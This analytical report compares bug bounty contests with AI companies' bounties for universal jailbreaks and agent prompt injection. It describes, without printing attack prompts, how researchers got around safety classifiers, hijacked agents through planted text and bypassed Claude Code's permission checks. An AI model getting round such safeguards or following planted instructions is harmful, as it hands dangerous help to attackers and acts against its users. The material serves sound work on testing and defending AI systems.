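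The average report in the spring contest would have passed this test easily. If only the first report of each flaw had counted, 127 of the 809 reports (about 16 percent) would have earned something. At those odds, a $100 fee discourages filing only when a successful report is expected to earn less than about $640. The fee should discourage people who submit everything their agent produces, but not people whose reports are mediocre.

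Jump raised its rewards at the same time. Until November 20 it paid double the standard amount, and triple for flaws in Solana's new voting system, with a maximum of $300,000. For a $300,000 reward, the fee is worth paying even with a one in 3,000 chance of success. This partly undoes the screening, but higher rewards also attract skilled researchers, and Jump presumably decided that it needed them more than it needed strict screening.

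Platforms may even be right to let through reports that are probably wrong if they concern the most dangerous flaws. *ZachXBT Criticizes Ripple’s $250,000 Bounty for the XRP Ledger Bug* (Daodu, 2026) describes a flaw that could have created 184 times the supply of the currency XRP. If a similar flaw could cause $100 million of damage, a report with a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it would save $100,000 on average, far more than an hour of an engineer's time costs. But anyone can call a flaw critical, so the reports with the boldest claims also include the most invalid ones. Charging a higher fee for reports that claim critical severity, and refunding it if the claim proved correct, would discourage exaggeration.

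### Researchers who cannot afford to be wrong

A $100 fee is trivial to a firm that runs agents on hundreds of projects, but it can be more than a week's income for a student in a poor country, who has to pay it before anyone reads the report.

New researchers would also pay more per success, because they make more mistakes. Someone whose reports succeed half the time would spend an average of $200 in fees for each one that earns a reward. A beginner who succeeds 5 percent of the time would spend $2,000, and would have a 36 percent chance of winning nothing from 20 reports. Even a careful researcher would lose the fee if someone else had already reported the flaw, which researchers can't check in advance.

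A fee for submitting reports could deter newcomers, which matters to sponsors as well as researchers because newcomers often find what regular participants miss. Intigriti has seen a sharp rise in first-time submitters since September 2025, and they send more reports in their first 30 days than beginners did a year earlier. Many are probably experimenting with AI, so the fee would fall on a group that submits many of the low-quality reports but also includes some future experts.

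A refundable deposit would cost skilled researchers less than a fee. If they lose a $100 deposit only when a report is invalid, someone who is right 90 percent of the time pays an average of $10 per report, compared with $100 under a fee. The deposit still deters nearly as many bad reports. For a $1,000 reward, it makes filing unprofitable when the report has less than a 9.1 percent chance of being valid, compared with 10 percent for a fee. Platforms could also refund deposits for honest duplicates. Code4rena kept the deposits from invalid bounty reports, while Jump destroys them and so can't gain a deposit by rejecting a valid report.

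Refunds would do little for beginners, because most of their reports fail. Giving each verified person a few free reports before requiring a deposit would help them more. With two free reports each, Firedancer's 162 contestants could have submitted at most 324 of the 809 reports without paying. This seems better than a flat fee, because the identity check stops people from collecting free reports under many names and the deposit makes it expensive to submit reports in bulk. It would still exclude people who can't or won't prove who they are, and there is no good measure of how many serious flaws they would have reported.

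### Why Code4rena closed

Code4rena announced in May 2026 that it would wind down, about three months after the volume of AI reports on HackerOne began to rise sharply. *Immunefi to absorb Code4rena bug bounty customers after shutdown decision*, a summary of a story in The Block, says Immunefi would take over Code4rena's bounty customers so that their programmes could continue. The summary mentions a surge in thefts and a steep fall in the money held in DeFi, but does not say that either caused the closure.

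AI may have made contests more expensive to run, but it didn't make them impossible. A platform that accepts reports from anyone has to judge whatever arrives, and Code4rena's judges were already dealing with hundreds or thousands per contest before the surge in AI-written reports. Sponsors could also get a cheap AI search without paying for a contest. These pressures may have contributed to Code4rena's decision to close, but other contests carried on. Firedancer's was under way when Code4rena was preparing to close, and the contest with 896 entrants that Xue and colleagues describe ended six months later.

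Competition on fees had already weakened Code4rena. In the post announcing free contests, Tong calls contest platforms simple, undifferentiated software and says Code4rena will stop charging platform fees indefinitely. After that, Code4rena earned no direct income from contests. Its owner, Zellic, hoped to benefit by recruiting auditors from the platform and having private audit clients with safer code. Tong mentions more than 10,000 registered researchers, about the number on Code4rena's home page in early 2025, so the company probably gave up its fees well before the flood of AI-written reports.

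Demand also seems to have been falling. Up to early 2025, Code4rena completed roughly 115 contests a year. QuickNode's later count of completed contests is only about 50 higher, although the number of registered researchers had risen by 60 percent. If that count dates from near the closure, contests had become much less frequent. Smaller security budgets would explain this, since projects with less money to protect have less reason to buy a contest. Customers moving to Sherlock, Cantina or Immunefi would also explain it.

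The evidence best supports a commercial explanation. Code4rena had no income from contests to cover rising costs, so its survival depended on Zellic still finding it useful. Falling demand would have made it less useful, and AI-written reports would have made it more expensive to run. We can't tell how much each contributed without knowing the number of contests and submissions per month and what the company spent on staff. If platforms are going to judge thousands of AI-written reports, a platform that charges no fee will need the sponsor or its owner to pay for the judging.

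## What AI companies pay for in model and agent bounties

When OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in April 2023, it offered up to $20,000 for flaws in its software and nothing for getting its models to misbehave. *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, by Programmer DD, reports that OpenAI excluded model safety problems because they are not discrete bugs that developers can fix directly. A developer can repair a smart contract by adding one missing check, but blocking one jailbreak may leave many rewordings of it working.

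In August 2024, Anthropic offered to pay for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* mentions an invitation-only programme that already paid for safety flaws in its public models. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) was therefore slightly wrong to report that no technology company yet had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot output.

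AI companies now run separate programmes for jailbreaks, for agents that attackers can turn against their users, and for ordinary security holes. The jailbreak programmes are mostly private.

### Prizes for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI both use a fixed list of forbidden questions to decide whether a jailbreak is universal. In OpenAI's biology bounty, a researcher had to find one prompt that got every question answered from a new chat without triggering the company's moderation system. The table gives the main rules, and a dash means the company's announcement does not state the rule.

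| Programme | Valid finding | Reward | Who may enter | Duplicates | What finders may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | One jailbreak that gets detailed answers to ten questions | Up to $15,000 | Invited researchers | Must be "novel" | — |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Detailed answers to eight questions | $10,000 for the first person to pass, $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak | Anyone | First only, though Anthropic paid two others | Subject to Anthropic's disclosure policy |
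| Anthropic, May 2025 | A universal jailbreak on weapons topics | Up to $25,000 | Invited researchers | — | — |
| OpenAI biology, July 2025 to July 2026 | One prompt that answers ten questions, later five | $25,000 | Vetted applicants | First only | Nothing, under a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI biology, since July 2026 | A universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's fixed challenge | $50,000 | Vetted applicants | — | Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement |
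| Anthropic cyber, since July 2026 | A jailbreak that unblocks hacking tasks in Claude Fable 5 | — | Security researchers | — | — |

In the 2024 test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block forbidden questions and answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost a lot to run, so Anthropic doubted that it was practical.

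Anthropic built a version that was cheaper to run and refused less often, and in February 2025 let the public attack it for a week. Participants tried to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no prizes until the third day. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. More people probably tried, because Anthropic's chart shows all 339 passing the first question, so the count may leave out those who failed it.

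Anthropic promised $30,000 in prizes for its jailbreak challenge but paid $55,000, because it decided to reward all four participants who passed all eight questions. Nobody had done so in the first five days, and all four succeeded in the last two. One team used a universal jailbreak. Another participant used one that Anthropic called borderline, which needed substantial changes for some questions and had to include parts of the answer to the last question. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

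Even so, the payout came to about $15 an hour. In the 2024 test, one $15,000 reward would have come to at most $5 an hour. People evidently took part for reasons besides money, as Sridhar and Ng found in ordinary bounties.

If Anthropic had ended the public challenge after five days, it would have reported that nobody had beaten the system. Later reports of no universal jailbreak could also reflect too little testing. In 2026, Anthropic reported that attackers had found one high-risk flaw and no universal jailbreak in a newer set of classifiers after 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. The February challenge produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. At that rate, 1,700 hours would produce none about 63 percent of the time, even if the new system were no stronger than the old one. The rate is a rough guess based on one success, and the attackers may have differed in skill. In tests with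 human attackers, one component of the new system, which reads each question and answer together, cut successful attempts by more than half, which is better evidence of progress.

### Nine answers out of ten

Paying only for a complete set of answers makes sense because someone trying to make a weapon has to get every step right. A jailbreak that works on a few questions is therefore much less dangerous than one that works on all of them. With a fixed list of questions, researchers also know in advance what they have to achieve, whereas a contest judge decides how severe a flaw is after seeing it.

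The drawback is that a researcher isn't entitled to any payment for a near miss. Suppose a jailbreak gets a full answer 90 percent of the time, independently for each question, and the researcher tries each question once. The jailbreak will work on all ten questions 35 percent of the time. If there were only five questions, it would work on all of them 59 percent of the time. In practice people can often retry, and one question may be much harder than the others, but adding questions still makes the prize harder to win.

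OpenAI has changed the number of questions in its bio bounties. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set ten questions for ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that acts on a user's behalf. It offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the agent to answer all ten, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept both prizes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set only five questions and dropped the $10,000 prize. Having fewer questions probably made the main prize easier to win, unless OpenAI kept the five hardest.

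All three versions allowed smaller awards for partial success, at OpenAI's discretion. A researcher who has four answers out of five therefore can't tell how much of the $25,000 depends on the last one, or whether it is worth another week of work. Code4rena's contestants couldn't predict their payment in dollars either, but they knew the points for each grade. OpenAI could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing the award for each number of questions answered.

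A fixed list still requires judgement. In the February 2025 challenge, Claude graded the answers by checking whether they shared enough detail with those of a model without safeguards. The grader refused to mark about 1 percent of submissions, and 10 percent on the fourth question. Anthropic later found that rerunning the grader would have changed the result for 0.26 percent of all submissions. It also regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth. People also had to decide which jailbreaks were universal, and $20,000 depended on that decision.

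In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. The programme covered GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 until July 27 and only GPT-5.6 after that, with newer models to follow. Researchers can now apply at any time instead of waiting for a new round.

A jailbreak can still be useful to an AI company after it has replaced the model the jailbreak worked on. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes checking the new model against jailbreaks that testers had found in earlier models. This gives OpenAI a reason to pay for jailbreaks in a model it will soon retire. However, researchers may be less keen to look for them if the target changes every few months.

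Anthropic moved to continuous testing earlier. Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of unreleased classifiers running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Four days after that programme closed, Anthropic moved its participants to a new one for Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media or public forums. These reports can be valuable even if the sender did not devise the jailbreak, because people who intend harm can already find it.

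### A jailbreak report that took two models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against helping hackers and was available to everyone. Researchers at Amazon got around those safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

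According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government learned of the report and on June 12 imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

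Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because weaker models that were already available found the same vulnerabilities in its tests, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. That is a good argument, but Anthropic also stood to gain from a low severity rating because it had a product to get back on sale. A sponsor with a refundable contest pot has a similar incentive.

There was no common scale for such a grade, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. In the version Anthropic published, a jailbreak gets a score on each of four questions:

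- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- On how many different hacking tasks does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily could an attacker learn of it?

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools is level 0, regardless of other factors. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it.

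The first question makes severity depend on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been severe. The flaw became public in December 2021 and every scanner now detects it, so a jailbreak that gets a model to find it today is level 0.

The last question makes severity depend on secrecy. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, can get zero. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it would be a mistake to set rewards this way, because a researcher could raise the reward by leaking the jailbreak. Anthropic has not said that its payments will follow the scale.

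Public claims cause similar disputes. In June 2026, a researcher said they had jailbroken Fable 5. According to Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Readers had no independent ruling of the kind an audit contest provides.

### Bounties for hijacked agents

A prompt injection harms the user, so it resembles an ordinary security flaw more closely than a jailbreak does. Accordingly, the programmes that pay for prompt injections are more open than those that pay for jailbreaks.

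OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. It pays for text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it take a harmful action or leak private information, if the attack works at least half the time. Other harmful behaviour by agents can qualify if the researcher shows that the harm is plausible and material. The programme also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around its controls on fake or banned accounts. It excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI handles serious ones through the biology bounty and similar private campaigns.

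The 50 percent rule exists because models respond differently to the same text from one run to the next, and it saves engineers from investigating one-off results they can't reproduce. But an attack that succeeds 10 percent of the time would fall short of the threshold on its own, even though an attacker who sent it to 1,000 people would hijack 100 agents.

The result also depends on how many runs the test includes, which OpenAI's announcement does not specify. In a test of ten runs, an attack with a true success rate of 50 percent has only a 62 percent chance of succeeding at least five times. An attack with a true success rate of 30 percent has a 15 percent chance, so a researcher with a weak attack could repeat the test until it passed.

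The programme pays up to $7,500 for high-severity problems that are consistently reproducible and come with clear recommendations for fixing them, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI decides the actual amount. The $100,000 figure in some coverage is the maximum for OpenAI's separate bounty for ordinary security flaws. Quinn reports in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that OpenAI had rewarded two findings within a few days of the launch, with an average payment of $500. The average payment in the security bounty over the previous three months was about $591.

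In November 2026 OpenAI raised the rewards in its security bounty, more than quadrupling, on average, the midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a critical flaw in a core product can earn a base reward of up to $30,000, or $100,000 if it is exceptional. Bonuses for good reports and for loyal researchers can bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI also applied the new rates to reports it had not yet paid for, and topped up any reward from the previous 30 days that would have been higher under them. This is sensible, because researchers who expect rewards to rise would otherwise have a reason to delay reporting their findings.

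The gap between the two bounties is hard to justify by harm alone. A user whose private emails reach a stranger is harmed equally whether a prompt injection or a flaw in OpenAI's servers caused the leak. OpenAI may pay less for prompt injections because they are easier to find or because each fix achieves less. OpenAI can move a report from one programme to the other, so a researcher's reward may depend heavily on which team handles it.

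Google opened a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025. It offered up to $20,000 for a flaw, or $30,000 with bonuses for quality and novelty. The highest rewards were for attacks that make a product take a harmful action or give up a user's data. Google excluded jailbreaks and asked people to report them through the product. Only the first report of a flaw earns money, as in Google's other bounties.

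Anthropic's public bounty on HackerOne covers the company's infrastructure and code, including its programming agent, Claude Code. Under the May 2026 rules published by Anthropic, jailbreaks and harmful content are out of scope. The other rules will look familiar to contest researchers:

| Question | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|
| What counts? | A flaw that Anthropic can reproduce, with a working proof of concept |
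| What does it pay? | The rules give no general scale, only $100 for some minor cases |
| Who may enter? | Anyone who is not on a sanctions list or living in a country under US sanctions |
| What about duplicates? | Only the first reproducible report earns a reward, and several flaws with one underlying cause earn one reward |
| What may researchers publish? | Nothing until Anthropic confirms in writing |

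Anthropic also closes theoretical reports written by AI, which puts the cost of checking an agent's output on the person who runs it.

Claude Code normally requires the user's permission before it runs a command, and researchers kept finding ways around this requirement. Anthropic was working on a broad fix for all of these bypasses, and warned that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. Contests use the same root-cause test, but Anthropic extended it to a fix that did not exist yet. This saves Anthropic from paying many times for one weakness. However, it also gives researchers little reason to look for bypasses that the fix would miss, because they can't see the fix and have to guess whether their findings count.

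### Gray Swan's contests

The Arena, a website where people compete for prizes by getting AI models to break their rules, is the closest thing in AI to an open audit contest. Gray Swan, a security company, launched it in September 2024. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a new version that opened on October 20, 2026, with a $300,000 prompt injection contest. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes. Contestants attacked agents in simulated environments, and Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until November 2.

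Sharing the cost of a contest makes more sense for AI companies than for most blockchain projects. A contestant who has learned to hijack one company's agent can try the same attack on the other companies' agents within minutes, and each sponsor learns how its model compares with the others.

Results from an earlier Arena contest support this. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that contestants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 of those attempts, about 3 percent, succeeded. Nearly every agent broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer.

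An audit contest judge would group the 60,000 successes that a single repair could fix, and might be left with a few dozen flaws. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, makes the same point about large collections of attacks in general, and reports that training agents on more of these attacks made the agents easier to hijack. A company that buys attacks by the thousand may be paying repeatedly for the same flaw. Counting successes instead of flaws also inflates the total, much like the contest advertising that Tong criticised.

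The Arena has become harder for amateurs. In the first contest, clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Setting up an attack on an agent now takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The Arena's Discord community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking without the company's work to keep people involved. Gray Swan now offers practice challenges and training certificates for beginners, and invites the best performers to paid testing work.

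Some of that work happens in private arenas, where vetted people who have signed non-disclosure agreements may attack models that have no safeguards. So Gray Swan combines an open contest with an invitation-only one, much as Code4rena did. Gray Swan learns from its public contests who is good at attacking models before it gives anyone access to a more dangerous one.

### How these programmes differ from audit contests

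Most AI programmes set a price for each flaw or offer a prize to the first person to succeed. In its February 2025 challenge, Anthropic promised to pay only the first person to find a universal jailbreak, even if ten people each found a different one. Code4rena would have counted ten different flaws as ten findings, though the finders would have shared a fixed pot. A prize for the first success gives researchers a reason to start early, but once someone has won, the others have no promised reward for finding another jailbreak.

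Most audit contests were open to anyone, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's private programmes choose participants in advance. Anthropic said in 2024 that starting with invitations would help it refine its process and give timely feedback, and that it planned to open the programme more widely later. Nine months later, it was still inviting people and again cited timely feedback as a reason. Triage takes a lot of work, as the large number of AI-written reports has since shown, but the February 2025 challenge handled 300,000 chats with an automatic grader, although a fixed list of questions is unusually easy to grade this way.

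The largest difference is what the public learns. Code4rena usually published every submission, including the rejected ones. OpenAI's four announcements of its biology bounties do not give the number of entrants, the hours they spent or the number of winners in any earlier round. An outsider can't tell whether the safeguards held, nobody skilled applied, or someone won and OpenAI fixed the problem. Outsiders also can't roughly estimate how many flaws were missed, as they can from contest reports, because they don't know how many people found each flaw.

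### Secrecy and legal protection

OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements for its earlier biology bounties covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. OpenAI did not explain why in its announcements, but part of the reason is presumably that the report of a successful biology jailbreak contains the forbidden answers. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous remain dangerous after OpenAI has blocked the prompt that produced them, whereas an old proof of concept is harmless to a smart contract project once the project has repaired its contract.

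A jailbreak may also take a long time to block. Anthropic's draft scale lets reviewers rate a jailbreak as more severe if it exploits something so basic to the model that it can't be fixed quickly. If researchers published such a jailbreak at a fixed deadline, as many do with software flaws, the attack might still work. In its HackerOne rules, Anthropic gives a similar reason for coordinating publication, to prevent harm to its services, its customers and others.

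These reasons strongly support keeping prompts and answers secret, but only weakly support withholding anything else. Three days after the February 2025 challenge ended, Anthropic published the number of participants, the hours they spent, how many people passed, the general types of attack that worked and the errors its grader had made. It named the winners the following week. Nobody could have used this information to make a weapon. OpenAI is also more open about ordinary security flaws. It assigns numbers to those that outsiders report in its systems and publishes them in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2025).

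*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that outside researchers need much better ways to report flaws in AI. It notes that people who find a flaw often post it on social media or tell a single company, even when it affects several. The paper proposes a standard report form and rules for how researchers should behave. It calls on AI companies to accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. It also recommends a shared system that sends each report to every company the flaw affects.

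Testing a model's safeguards often means breaking the company's terms of use, so a researcher without an invitation risks losing their account or, at worst, being sued. In its HackerOne rules, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, but it alone decides what counts as good faith, and the programme excludes jailbreaks. The promise therefore gives much less reassurance to people who want to study jailbreaks without joining a private programme.

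Companies can reasonably worry that a broad promise would protect criminals, since a researcher and a criminal may type the same words. Anthropic already has this problem. It expects Fable 5's classifiers to block legitimate penetration testing and bug bounty work until it has better ways to recognise people it can trust. But a promise that applies only to people who report what they find within a few days would do little for a criminal who wants to keep the jailbreak. Someone could still file a report as cover after getting caught, so the company would have to exclude reports that arrive after it has started an investigation. With those conditions, the promise seems to carry little risk for companies.

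Sharing reports between companies is harder. Read literally, OpenAI's earlier agreements would have barred researchers from showing a rival company a winning prompt that also worked on its model. Anthropic's HackerOne rules are better on this point because they let researchers report similar flaws to other companies. The earlier Arena contest suggests that this freedom matters, since attacks often worked on several models.

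However, a jailbreak is more likely to leak when more companies receive it. If each company has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, telling ten companies creates about a 10 percent chance of a leak. Monero's developers told only the projects that had the same flaw, and someone still exploited it. A neutral body could reduce the risk by testing each reported jailbreak on every major model and sending the details only to the companies whose models failed.

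## Which contest rules carry over to flaws in AI systems

The argument for running audit contests on AI systems has five premises:

1. A third party can check a finding.
2. A judge can count findings by root cause.
3. A judge can set severity by the loss a flaw could cause.
4. A repair removes the flaw before attackers use it.
5. The reward beats whatever else the finder could do with the flaw.

Even smart contracts don't fully meet these conditions. For example, Venus didn't fix a reported flaw, and a capped bounty often pays far less than a theft would. Jailbreaks and hijacked agents fall short of different conditions, so some contest rules carry over to only one of them.

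### Checking an attack that works only sometimes

A proof of concept for a smart contract gives the same result every time it runs on the same code and balances, but an attack on a language model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a Gray Swan contest in which 464 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 models. They reran a sample of the successful attacks on the models each had already beaten, and many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. A judge who ran each attack only once would reject many real ones.

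Suppose a sponsor wants to pay for attacks that work half the time and reject attacks that work a fifth of the time. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each run, independently of the others, the chance of at least k successes in n runs is the sum of

C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n−i)

for every i from k to n, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. The table gives a reasonable pass mark for each number of runs.

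| Runs | Successes needed | Chance that a 20% attack passes | Chance that a 50% attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 26% | 19% |
| 10 | 4 | 12% | 17% |
| 20 | 7 | 9% | 6% |
| 28 | 10 | 4% | 4% |

Bringing the rates of both mistakes below 5 percent takes 28 runs. A pass mark of 14 successes would reject many attacks that truly work half the time. If the sponsor also cares about attacks that succeed less often, the test needs more runs. Telling an attack that works 10 percent of the time from one that works 2 percent of the time takes about 90.

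Researchers can also pass the test by filing many weak attacks. Someone who files 20 attacks that each work a fifth of the time has a 55 percent chance of at least one passing the 28-run test. If the judge retests every passing attack with another 28 runs, the chance that at least one passes both tests falls to about 3 percent. An attack that works half the time still has a 91 percent chance of passing both.

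Organisers also need a way to decide whether each run succeeded, which is often easy when the attack hijacks an agent. In most of the contest's scenarios, an ordinary program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, such as making a particular payment. A language model then scored how well the agent's reply hid this from the user. The organisers had not tuned the passing score on their own data, so a contest that pays real money would do better to base payment on the action alone.

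Jailbreaks are harder to check because the judge has to grade text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 responses that one automated grader had marked harmful, and human readers judged only 1,437 of them, or 22 percent, to be harmful. Four other graders did only slightly better than chance on average. Some of the attacks made the problem worse by trying thousands of versions of a question and keeping the response that a grader rated most harmful, which selects for the grader's mistakes. A bounty hunter can exploit those mistakes without meaning to, just by submitting many answers. If a grader wrongly marks 1 percent of harmless answers as harmful, someone who submits 300 harmless answers has a 95 percent chance of at least one false success.

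Graders also reject real jailbreaks. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, left harmful answers unchanged but put harmless-looking text around them. Each of the three chat models used as graders then reversed its verdict in 57 to 100 percent of cases, and a single sentence of refusal at the start accounted for much of the change. A researcher with a working jailbreak could therefore lose a prize because the model began by refusing before it answered.

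Anthropic's February 2025 challenge suggests that the problems with judging jailbreaks are manageable, since rerunning its automatic grader would have changed very few results. But the grader relied on a fixed list of questions and on reference answers, and nobody should give an open crowd reference answers about chemical weapons. An outside judge can therefore check a jailbreak, but it has to be an expert body that the company trusts with the answers, and a person should confirm every prize. For attacks on agents, almost anyone with access to the test can verify the result.

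A successful test may not resemble real use. In the Gray Swan contest, attackers could read the whole conversation before writing their text, which a stranger who plants text on a website normally can't do. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound. Proofs of concept for smart contracts can have the same weakness, so the rules for both kinds of contest should define in advance what the attacker may know and control.

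### One weakness or many

An audit contest judge groups reports of flaws that one repair would fix. Prompts that expose flaws in an AI system don't identify a faulty line of code, so an AI contest could group them by wording, method or repair.

Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact copies, which left 8,648 successful attacks, so two attacks that differed by one word counted separately. They also found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all from one person, and covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. Another contained 19 attacks from nine people.

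Those nine people would earn the following amounts under Code4rena's formula if every attack were high severity. The last row assumes that one repair stops seven people's attacks and that the other two people's attacks need a second repair.

| Grouping | Findings | Total points | What each person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| By wording | 19 | 190 | 10 points per attack |
| By method | 1 | 2.72 | 0.30 points |
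| By repair | 2 | 12.27 | 0.54 points for each of the seven, 4.25 for each of the two |

Grouping submissions by wording rewards people for rephrasing the same flaw. The person with 63 near-copies would collect 630 points, about 20 times the total for all the serious flaws in the Numoen contest. Grouping by wording also makes it impossible to tell whether contestants are running out of flaws to find. In the Gray Swan contest, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts until the end. That could mean the models had an endless supply of weaknesses, or that contestants were reusing the same few.

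Grouping by method has the opposite problem, because a judge can define a method as broadly as they like. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks into 27 strategies, but the average attempt used about four of them, so a judge would have to pick one. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four ways within ten days and traced all four to the same flaw. If a judge accepted that flaw as one root cause, the four teams would share 6.14 points instead of earning 10 each. But the diagnosis is of little use to a company without a repair that stops all four attacks.

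Grouping many variants of an attack as one finding can also hide attacks that still work. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends measuring the share of harmful requests that at least one variant of an attack gets through. If one variant works on 40 of 100 requests and another works on a different 40, the pair covers 80. A company that fixes only the better-known variant is still vulnerable on the other 40 requests, and a judge who merged the two would have paid little for the report of the second variant.

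Grouping attacks by repair is the closest match to the rule for smart contracts. A company can build a repair from one person's attack, run everyone else's attacks against it, and count the ones it stops as duplicates. *Rapid Response* (2024) evaluated repairs in a similar way, measuring how well they stopped the kind of attack they were built from, how well they stopped variants not used to build them, and how often the repaired system refused harmless requests.

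"Stopped" needs a definition, since a repaired model may still fail occasionally. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) suggests that an attack on a randomised system counts as covered once its chance of success is below a chosen threshold. If that threshold is 5 percent, an attack has to fail 59 times in a row before the company can be 95 percent confident that its chance of success is below the threshold, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

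The company chooses the repair, which is a problem because it could ban its agent from making any payments and then declare every payment attack a duplicate. Similarly, Anthropic warned that one planned fix would cover most ways around Claude Code's permission checks. A limit on how many harmless tasks the repaired agent may refuse would rule out the crudest repairs of this kind. A fixed prize pot would also help, because the company would then save no money by treating reports as duplicates.

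Repairs can still overlap, since one built from attack A may stop attack B even if one built from B doesn't stop A. The simplest rule is to count the repairs the company uses and assign each attack to the first repair that stops it. Nobody seems to have tried this in a paid contest, so how much disagreement it would cause is unknown.

### Severity without a price

A judge can at least estimate how much money a contract flaw exposes, but there is no such figure for a jailbreak that helps with a weapon. Experts could easily disagree about whether the jailbreak raises the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in a million or one in a thousand, which would make the expected loss either $10,000 or $10 million.

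The quality of the answers also matters, and it varies between jailbreaks. Anthropic found that some attacks that got past its first classifiers also made the model worse at science. The model's score on a test of doctoral-level questions fell from 74 percent to as low as 32. Anthropic's draft severity scale for hacking jailbreaks accounts for this by scoring a jailbreak lower if it produces a mix of good and bad output and the attacker needs expertise to tell which is which.

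Audit contests can reward flaws without estimating the exact loss each one could cause. Code4rena gave a high-severity flaw 10 points whether it endangered $50,000 or $50 million, so its judges only had to put flaws in the right category. Judges can do the same for jailbreaks, using a scale with a few levels. Numerical loss thresholds like Sherlock's and rewards set as a percentage of the money at risk don't carry over.

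Code4rena also counted private data as an asset, so one of its judges could have graded a leaked mailbox as high severity without deciding what the emails were worth. Other harms from hijacked agents are harder to grade by severity. In one of the contest's scenarios, planted text makes an assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user could lose nothing or the whole contract.

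Agents that can spend money come closest to smart contracts. For these, a judge can estimate the loss as

users exposed × success rate × spending limit.

If text planted on a web page works against half of the 10,000 users' agents that read it, and each agent can spend $500, the loss could reach $2.5 million. A $50 spending limit would reduce that to $250,000. A company could therefore lower the severity of every payment flaw by lowering the limit, and this should count in its favour because users would be safer. The estimate is still less certain than for a smart contract, because banks can reverse some payments and nobody knows how many people will visit the page.

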